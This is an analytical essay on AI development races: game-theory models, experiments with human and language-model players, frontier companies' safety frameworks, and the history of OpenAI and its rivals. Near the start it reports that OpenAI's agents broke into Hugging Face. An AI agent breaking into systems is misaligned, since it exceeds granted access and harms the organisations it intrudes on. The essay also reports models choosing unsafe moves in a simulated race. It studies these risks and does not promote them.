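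In the two-developer game, a second racer raises the chance of disaster from 25% to 40%. Suppose instead that one racer were enough to make it 40%. A developer facing a fast rival would then expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × D from going slow and 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × D from going fast. Going fast would be better by 24 whatever the value of D, as Tan argues. If D were 1,000, the developer would expect to lose 370 by going fast and 394 by going slow. With the original probabilities, it would still expect to lose 370 by going fast but only 242.5 by going slow, so it would go slow.

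In a case between these extremes, if a second racer raised the chance of disaster by one percentage point, from 39% to 40%, going fast would remain the better reply to a fast rival until D reached 2,390. A developer's choice depends on the danger it adds itself, which can be small even when the total danger is very large.

Each developer probably adds some danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone had won a race to AGI, which suggests that each frontier developer can cause its own accidents. A developer close behind the leader can also pressure the leader to test less, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A company far from the frontier can more reasonably think that its choice hardly matters, but it also has little chance of winning.

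Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. This follows if the disaster only convinces people that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. But it could also convince them that their AI is less likely to be safe, which does affect the decision to deploy. If the chance of a safe AGI in the numerical example fell from 80% to 40%, V would have to exceed 25, rather than 12.5, for leading to be better than following. OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in.

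### Race trap or trust dilemma

If developers are in a race trap, each will break an agreement to slow down unless someone enforces it. In a trust dilemma, an agreement can hold without enforcement if each developer is confident that the others are keeping it.

At the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a deliberately neutral model in which either situation can arise. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of coming first falls from a half to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The countries are in a race trap if

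(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and in a trust dilemma if c is larger. The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth nothing and a slow country has a 10% chance of beating a fast one, the gain is 40. The race trap then lasts until the cost of the added danger exceeds 40.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar model to argue that a trust dilemma is more likely. Each side either builds superintelligence or refrains. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains as much as the other loses, but if it loses control, both suffer doom. Building it alone is worse than mutual restraint whenever the chance of doom exceeds W ÷ (W + K), where W is how good winning is and K is how bad doom is. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times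 as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who argues that nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to AGI. Countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, but on the view Ash criticises, building an AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back would therefore have nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheated and succeeded. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is far above 50%. In the post's model, the threshold is 50% only when doom is as bad as winning is good. A country can also hold back without any threat of retaliation if the danger from its own AI is reason enough.

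People can differ on how bad doom would be compared with how good winning would be. A reader of the post pointed out that getting superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Someone who believed that might value winning as highly as they feared doom.

Other people have treated even a tiny risk of doom as too much. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, would not proceed if the chance was more than about three in a million. Taken literally, that limit implies that Compton thought the end of the world was some 330,000 times as bad as the bomb was good. The project continued because the calculated chance was slightly lower, a degree of precision that Polborn calls "pure fantasy". Even someone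 who thinks a catastrophe would be enormously bad can still go ahead after accepting a low enough estimate of the risk.

RAND's model and the LessWrong model both assume that two racers create no more danger than one. This assumption rules out the third possibility in the two-developer game, in which going slow is best even against a fast rival. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing it would change the game. A reply to another reader under the LessWrong post contains a similar concession, that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, refraining might be best whatever the other side did.

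Tan objects that RAND describes countries deciding whether to start a race, when the race has already begun and each player should expect its rival to accelerate. In a trust dilemma, that expectation is enough to keep everyone racing. But developers can change their speed from month to month, so two that are racing could still agree to slow down together. They can't take back an AGI once they have deployed it, so Tan's model fits the final decision to deploy better than the years of development before it.

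### What could end the race

In the two-developer game, charging developers for going fast or guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize could end the race trap. When D is 80, a fairly modest charge or share would be enough.

| Change to the game | Amount that creates a trust dilemma | Amount that makes going slow always better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charge for going fast | More than 4 | More than 10.5 |
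| Loser's share of the prize | More than about 7% | More than 17.5% |

Tan proposes both remedies. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so a developer would have to hand over a large deposit before deploying AGI, and would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice the catastrophe cost to one player, because the disaster would hit both. In the earlier numerical example it would be 200. But Tan calculates this as if the developer would lose the deposit only if its AGI turned out to be unsafe. If it lost the deposit for any uncertified deployment, as proposed, 40 would have the same effect, because a 20% chance of losing 200 is an expected loss of 40. Tan concedes that no company or government could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

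Developers could share the prize through a *windfall clause*, an agreement to distribute part of any enormous profits from AI. In Tan's example, the follower would have to receive 40% of AGI's value to close the suicide region. A much smaller share is enough in the two-developer game, where racing adds to the danger and developers therefore already have some reason to slow down. A windfall clause would do little to satisfy a founder who wants to be remembered as the first to build AGI, because it only divides money.

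A one-sided promise to go slow works better in some games than in others. If one developer in the race trap promises to go slow whatever its rival does, the rival goes fast and gains 47.5, while the developer that keeps its promise loses 12.5. In a trust dilemma, the same promise would persuade the rival to slow down if the rival believed it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one-sided commitments. In their model, firms can adjust their speed by degrees, and when one credibly commits to a slower pace, the others feel less pressure and slow down too.

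In the race trap, two developers could instead each promise to go slow only while the other does. If each could detect cheating quickly and respond, neither could keep the 47.5 from racing alone, so they would be choosing between 43.5 each from going slow and −2 each from racing. Abraham and colleagues study a version in which countries choose their pace again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. If each country would gain 10 overall by accelerating alone when AGI arrives, and the chance of arrival is 10% per round, cooperation holds if steady development gives a country about 1.1 more per round than racing ahead. If the chance is 50%, steady development has to give it 10 more.

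AI companies may fail even the easier test, because customers tend to move to the company with the best model. The threat of a permanent race could still hold them back if both would earn more by going slowly together than by racing together. But that threat weakens as AGI approaches, because fewer rounds are left in which to carry it out. Tan expects something similar from inspections, which would let a leader take its time if they proved that a rival was years away, but could set off a sprint if they proved it was weeks away.

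A merger would remove the competition. A single owner of both companies in the two-developer game would get a combined 87 if both went slow, 35 if one went fast and −4 if both did, so it would keep both slow. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend mergers, as well as joint projects and shared discoveries to reduce hostility between teams that stay separate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a competitor can help if it is a cautious public project. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a government-backed developer that put safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more careful too.

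*The IAEA Solution* describes a way for rivals to avoid some races without merging. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they are not building weapons. In a similar bargain over AI, the leader would share other technical discoveries with a laggard that agreed not to pursue a dangerous technology. Each side would keep to the agreement because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. When technological leadership is very valuable, however, the bargain works only for certain sizes of gap between the leader and the laggard.

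## Evidence that competition makes people and companies take more risk

Very few researchers have used a game about AI to test whether real people race as game-theoretic models predict, so much of the evidence comes from other kinds of contest and from how AI companies behave.

### A race game with real players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe move took the company forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid a few pence more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won £2, and players who tied got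 £1 each.

Players who won or tied could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to how often they had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair, for those who had done so in every round. In a 60% game, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers faced no risk of a setback.

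The prize made unsafe moves very tempting. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always played safe would earn £1.18 each. A player who made a single unsafe move against a safe opponent would win outright and could expect about £1.99 even in the 90% game, because one unsafe move in nine carries only a 10% risk. But if both players made unsafe moves in every round, they could earn much less than two safe players.

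| Maximum risk of a setback | Expected earnings if both always play safe | Expected earnings if both always play unsafe | Share of moves that were unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | 64% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | 56% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main predictions, putting them on public record before collecting any data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they played unsafe. Both predictions failed. Players were equally reckless at 60% and 90%, and those who chose riskier gambles played unsafe no more often than the rest.

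The design may partly explain the first failure. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% makes constant unsafe play far more costly, but it lowers the expected earnings from a single unsafe move only from £2.06 to £1.99. A player who hoped to get ahead with one unsafe move at the end therefore had almost the same reason to try it in both games.

The researchers added the 10% game after seeing the early results. Players in it were more reckless, but the comparison is unreliable because a different mix of people took part. About 69% of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% game and 43% in the 90% game. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

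Fernández Domingos and Han found little effect of risk, then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Exploratory analysis like this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because someone who looks for many patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players answered unsafe moves with unsafe moves. The odds of an unsafe move (the chance of making one divided by the chance of not making one) were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. A player with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a safe move would have about a 65% chance after an unsafe one.

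The size of this effect depends on the statistical model. A simpler model gives an estimate of 2.3 times. The preregistered model, which allows each pair to have its own general level of recklessness, gives only 1.3 times, and that result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. But the pairs were strangers matched at random, so if both members of a pair were unusually reckless, one had probably influenced the other. The preregistered model may therefore remove part of the effect when it adjusts for each pair's general level of recklessness.

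The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each additional step behind was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of an unsafe move. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out how each player behaved in the first round. Among players who had just played unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to do so again. Winners also played unsafe more often than losers, as expected, since unsafe moves are faster.

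### What a £2 prize can show about companies

Every player in the experiment had a rival. There was no comparison group that played alone or for a shared prize, so the results don't show how much of the unsafe play competition caused. Some players might have chosen the faster, better-paid option anyway.

Older experiments reviewed by Fernández Domingos and Han did vary the competition. Participants often gambled more when a gamble could improve their rank, when they were unlikely to win otherwise, and when the winner took most of the prize. The effect also depended on the contest's rules, players' gender and whether they had won or lost before. These experiments support the general idea that competition encourages risk-taking, but few had players choose repeatedly between speed and safety.

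In the race game, people who avoided risky bets chose unsafe development about as often as people who liked them. If the same holds in companies, replacing a bold chief executive with a cautious one might change less than expected as long as the company's rivals stayed the same. But the bets used to measure people's attitude to risk involved winning or losing only about a pound, and they may be a poor measure of how someone would treat a risk to their company or their life.

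Besides playing for small stakes, the players were anonymous, could not talk to each other and would never meet again. The heads of AI companies know one another, have employed many of the same people at different times and have reputations to protect. These differences could make companies more careful than the players, but companies also answer to investors, who could make them less careful.

A more important difference is who gets hurt when a risk goes wrong. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied, so a player who was losing could play unsafe without risking a penalty. In the two-developer game, both developers lose D in a disaster, whoever caused it. A developer trailing in a real race would likewise be adding to a danger it shared. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people behave when their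 haste could harm everyone.

Fernández Domingos and Han also calculated what would happen if players gradually copied whichever strategies earned most. If players copied reliably, almost everyone would end up playing unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% or 60%, and safe when it was 90%. Real players were far less consistent. To match their behaviour, the researchers had to assume that people copied success only slightly more often than they would by chance. For example, if two strategies differed in earnings by £1, a player would adopt the more profitable one 62% of the time instead of 50%. People followed the incentives in this game only loosely, which is a reason for caution about models that assume developers calculate their best move exactly.

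### Language models in the same game

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so it would be convenient to use AI models instead. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race and compared them with the human volunteers.

| Player | Share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
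| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average on this measure was close to the human average, but it played differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the program's predictive power for humans and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

The models also varied much less than the volunteers did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, and the volunteers showed all eleven. GPT-5-nano kept to three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its games. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so its play changed with the risk far more than the volunteers' did.

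Small changes in the instructions could have a larger effect than everything else. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk rather than avoided it raised its share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, scores on a measure of risk appetite were almost unrelated to unsafe play. If a researcher described the executives as bold, the models would therefore race recklessly, mostly because of that description.

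Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and calculated expected earnings correctly 17% of the time. This shows that a model can make sensible-looking moves without keeping track of the race. Qwen2.5-7B is small and much older than Claude Opus 5, so the test doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 was confused.

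They conclude that researchers shouldn't substitute models' choices for those of human participants, even when the averages match. They don't claim that the models' choices in the game show how safe the models are in general.

Some of the models also played against two, three or four rivals, which could in principle test the conflicting theories about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time in three-player races, 27% in four-player races and 22% in five-player races. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the number of rivals may not have caused the differences.

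### Races between scientists

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines how competition affects people whose careers are at stake by studying structural biologists. These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit, and a team can finish sooner by working less carefully.

They had two advantages over someone studying AI companies. Biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with dates that show how long the work took. The archive also records objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment captured, that don't depend on how important or fashionable the protein is.

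Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to estimate how often other researchers would cite its structure. Proteins near the top of the resulting ranking were 60% more likely than those near the bottom to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished the structures of the top proteins more than two months faster, but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly enough to move a structure from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter.

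Hill and Stein tested whether structures of important proteins are worse because those proteins are harder to get right. They compared other scientists with structural genomics groups, whose publicly funded scientists have the job of mapping a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty explained the poor quality of important structures, it should have affected both kinds of scientist equally, but the drop in quality was smaller among the structural genomics groups.

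Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they told scientists from several fields that a hypothetical project faced more or less competition. Those told to expect more competition said they would work faster and carry out fewer quality checks. They were assigned to the versions at random, so the difficulty of the project can't explain the difference. The survey measured only what scientists expected to do, but together with the archive's record of what biologists did, it makes a stronger case that competition causes hasty work.

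Scientists in this field rarely know how far a rival has got, but fear of one was apparently enough to make them hurry. That fear may have been excessive. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists think the consequences of being beaten "are catastrophic when they're probably not". AI developers also have to guess what their rivals are keeping private.

Later teams usually redid the poor structures, and most of the lost quality eventually came back. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per new attempt. A first AI system built in haste could be replaced in the same way only if its failures were survivable. The study also measured the quality of results rather than danger, so its figures can't be converted into a probability of disaster.

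Simulation games are meant to resemble the real situation more closely. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, teams act as governments and AI companies through several imagined years of progress. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, describes what facilitators saw over dozens of games. Races between teams tended to destabilise the simulated world, and avoiding catastrophe usually depended on cooperation.

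These games can bring out moves that a two-option model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's technology or breaking a treaty, but they are poor evidence of how likely any of this is. The designers decided how dangerous haste would be when they wrote the rules, and the facilitators were reporting patterns from sessions they had run themselves. There was no matching set of games without a race to compare them with. Players risked nothing, and someone asked to play an ambitious chief executive may race because the role seems to require it.

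### Safety promises that depend on rivals

AI companies' own rules provide more direct evidence about them. Frontier developers publish voluntary safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they intend to have in place before training or releasing a model with those abilities. Several now contain exceptions that apply if a rival is less careful.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI listed this clause as a change from its earlier framework, and Fortune (2025) reported that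 it drew criticism. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The conditions limit how far OpenAI could go, but if the least careful developer sets the standard, all the others can lower their own standards to just above that level. Each company might also correctly conclude that its own change adds little to the total danger, even though five such changes together could add a lot.

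A less conspicuous part of the framework may matter more. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, one factor it always considers is the existing risk from other companies' models. OpenAI doesn't have to announce when this factor affects the decision.

Google DeepMind went further in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that some safeguards do society little good unless all relevant developers use them, and that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more careful than its least careful rival.

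Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has changed the most. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, which researches AI governance. The May 2025 version already had an exception. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

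In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and turned the exception into its starting point. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that it can't commit to the second list alone. An appendix sets out when the behaviour of competitors would oblige it to wait. The promises to delay apply to AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, they come to this:

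| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has a clear lead over every competitor | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All competitors at this level can make a strong case for safety | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply | To make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
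| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No specific promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three and is not in Anthropic's appendix. It describes the situation that theories of AI races predict is the most dangerous. This situation may also be the most likely one, if leads remain as short as they were in November 2026. Anthropic does say that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which it made explicit in an April revision.

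Anthropic is promising to go slow if the others do, like a player in what game theorists call a trust dilemma. This promise is useful because it gives a cautious competitor some assurance. But Anthropic would need "strong evidence" about the precautions of every relevant rival, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

### Why Anthropic changed its promise

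Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the company didn't think it made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy gives a similar reason. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

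When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it gave a fuller account in which competition was only part of the problem. Its tests could no longer establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they would help someone make a weapon, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had also become less interested in regulating AI safety. Finally, some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later might be impossible for any company to achieve alone, and it cited a RAND finding that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

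Under its original promise, Anthropic would have had a reason to stop if a safeguard proved impossible. Competition helps explain why it changed the promise instead. The company feared pausing while careless rivals continued, but acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". It weakened its commitment because it expected competitive pressure, before the commitment had forced it to pause.

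Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely considered this a broken promise. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had eased its commitments because of competitive pressure. Mowshowitz thought this description was oversimplified but not wrong.

Kaplan's explanation is stronger evidence than a typical public statement because it was embarrassing for Anthropic, which had built its reputation on caution. Saying that the old safeguards had proved unnecessary would have been more flattering. But blaming competitors is more comfortable than admitting to a wish for revenue, and either competitive pressure or that wish could have led to the same revision.

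Competition can also improve safety when developers copy each other's precautions to win customers, staff or a better reputation. Anthropic calls this a *race to the top*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one, and some companies later added filters against biological weapons. Anthropic credits its own example, but it isn't a neutral judge, and the other companies may have had other reasons. The companies then adopted similar exceptions too, either by copying one another or independently.

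### Hurried tests and delayed releases

Testing and release decisions show what a company has done, not just what it is prepared to do under its framework. When OpenAI published its April 2025 framework, The Decoder noted recent reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. The Financial Times had reported that month that staff and outside testers were getting days for work that had previously taken months, including about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still checked its models for catastrophic risks.

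Both accounts could be true. A program can try thousands of harmful requests in an afternoon, so a week of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a month did in 2022. But automated tests mostly find the kinds of problems that someone already thought to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

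Developers have also held models back. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that its model was by then not as far ahead of what the public already had. By waiting, Anthropic probably lost the chance to be first with a popular chatbot, which is good evidence that it was willing to give something up. ChatGPT's launch had made releasing Claude less likely to speed up the race, though it hadn't made Claude itself any safer.

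In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, and Sam Altman pointed out that the company couldn't take the model back once people had downloaded it. The delay lasted a few weeks. Two months earlier, Anthropic had put stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on a new model without being sure it needed them. The company later said the cost had been reasonable. These cases suggest that competition leaves room for precautions that are inexpensive or brief, but they don't show whether a developer would accept a delay long enough to make it fall behind its competitors.

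The companies clearly consider competitors' behaviour in these decisions, since they have written it into their rules and cited it as a reason for their timing. How much danger this has added is unknown. A shorter test adds risk only if a longer one would have revealed a serious problem that the company would then have fixed. A developer could measure this by continuing to test a model with the same methods for six months after release and publishing what it found in each month. If nearly all the serious problems appeared in the first week, the shorter schedule would have made little difference. If they were still appearing in the third month, as the GPT-4 tester's experience suggests they might, the company would have some idea of what it had missed by hurrying.

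## The argument that someone worse would build it anyway

A developer that plans to relax its safeguards when a rival does is relying on an old idea, which also persuaded several founders to start their companies. The *counterfactual argument* is the claim that building AI does no added harm, or does good, because others would build it anyway and do it worse. It has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not this developer takes part.
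2. The outcome depends on who builds it.
3. This developer would do it better than the others.
4. Its taking part doesn't speed up the race so much that the extra danger cancels the benefit.

Suppose the leading developer's AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful newcomer's AI would have a 15% chance, and the newcomer has a one in three chance of overtaking the leader. If the newcomer's arrival changed nothing else, the overall risk would fall from 30% to 25%. But if competition made both companies hurry, and this added six percentage points to the risk from each, the overall risk would be 31%, so the newcomer would have made a catastrophe more likely despite being more careful than the leader.

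Even when joining the race is better than doing nothing, a founder could instead put the same people and money into safety research that any developer could use, or into campaigning for rules that bind all developers.

### How one rival became five

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", in which case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the leading AGI laboratory, the year before. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's replies.

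Musk gave a more personal account when the case came to trial in 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported his testimony that OpenAI exists because Larry Page of Google called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source non-profit. The jury had only Musk's word for that private conversation. Altman's email is better evidence because he wrote it long before the lawsuit, although he was also trying to recruit Musk, who feared Google.

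The founders planned several protections. In an email OpenAI has published, Altman proposed that the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped the laboratory would enter the field "as a neutral group" and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company winning.

OpenAI began competing with DeepMind at once. On the day of the launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000. Ten weeks after the launch, Musk wanted to give the company "a high sense of urgency". A few days later, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

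In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is concealed in the published version, had already warned Musk that OpenAI could "increase the risk to the world" by giving AI research away. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, partly agreed. He replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, if only because it helped with recruitment.

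Staying close to Google also took money. By 2017 the founders had concluded that a non-profit couldn't raise enough, Roytburg reports, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI, Musk wrote that it had no chance of mattering against DeepMind without a complete overhaul, according to Quartz (2026). The counterfactual argument creates this pressure, because a careful developer that falls far behind can't replace a careless one. It has to match its rivals' spending, and then it has to satisfy investors just as its rivals do.

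The founders of OpenAI also soon distrusted one another. According to Fortune (2026), Altman testified that they had started it partly because they didn't think AGI should be "under the control of any one person", and that Musk's attempts to gain more control had worried him. OpenAI's lawyer implied that Musk's fears about safety grew whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The verdict didn't settle whose account was right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the substance of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

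By then other founders had applied the same reasoning to OpenAI. Seven of its former leaders formed Anthropic (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Musk launched xAI to correct what he saw as the failings of OpenAI and Google. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and the next month announced Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Its launch statement also promised to advance AI's capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

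| New developer | Developers already in the race | What the founders said would be different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Google DeepMind | A non-profit with no need to earn a return |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Careful development that others would copy |
| xAI, 2023 | The above and Anthropic | A "maximum truth-seeking" AI |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | The above and xAI | No products before a safe superintelligence |

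No newcomer replaced the developer that had worried its founders. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are all still at the frontier.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim that somebody will build powerful AI is much harder to deny in 2026 than it was in 2015. There are now many capable developers, and when one pulls ahead the others catch up quickly. But the founders who relied on this premise helped make it true. When Altman wrote to Musk, very few organisations had both the money and the wish to build AGI, so a government that wanted to slow them down would have had few to deal with. Each new company gave the next founders another reason to think that stopping was hopeless.

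The companies have also helped prevent regulation, so they can't treat its absence as something outside their control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that OpenAI has opposed some regulations, including limits on training with copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in a race with China.

The argument that somebody will build AGI anyway also leaves open when it will be built. Even if AGI was certain to arrive eventually, the world has two fewer years to prepare if a developer's participation brings it forward by two years. Amodei himself thinks a delay of this length could greatly reduce the danger. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz criticises him for ruling out stronger measures, in a January 2026 essay, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

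In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that it matters who builds AI, because a developer decides which safeguards to install, how carefully to train a model and whether to hold it back "when something looks wrong". He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This argument is convincing for misuse, since a company can choose to block requests for help with a biological weapon. It is less convincing if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. In the January essay, Amodei pointed out that developers share many training and alignment techniques, which could fail everywhere for the same reason. If they did, it would matter less which company came first.

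A founder who expects to do better than the others also has to predict what the company will be like years later, when it has thousands of employees and a lot to lose. OpenAI's first announcement described it as free of any obligation to make money, but by 2026 it was planning to sell shares. Musk told the jury that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to profit from it, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Axios noted that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted racist messages and produced sexual images of adults without their consent. These failures are far from a catastrophe, but they do little to support the view that xAI's entry made the industry more careful.

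In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still trying to outdo each other's models. OpenAI may believe that nobody has met the condition, but a company that judges for itself whether a rival is careful enough will seldom have to keep such a promise.

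The danger that a newcomer adds is the hardest part to measure. In most of the models of AI races discussed earlier, extra competitors make a race more dangerous, though in Polborn's they make it safer. OpenAI's early emails show competition raising salaries and creating urgency, but neither is the same as skipping a safety test. The emails also show that the founders' entry changed how people behaved within weeks, so the founders couldn't assume the race would have gone on in the same way without them.

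### The race to the top

Amodei also has a more ambitious reason for taking part, arguing that a careful developer can improve the others without beating them, through the race to the top. In November 2026 he described how this works in recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

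This partly answers the objection about adding competitors. A careful developer that never came first could still lower everyone's risk. In the earlier numerical example, a newcomer with no chance of overtaking the leader would do good if its influence lowered the leader's risk by more than the added competition raised it.

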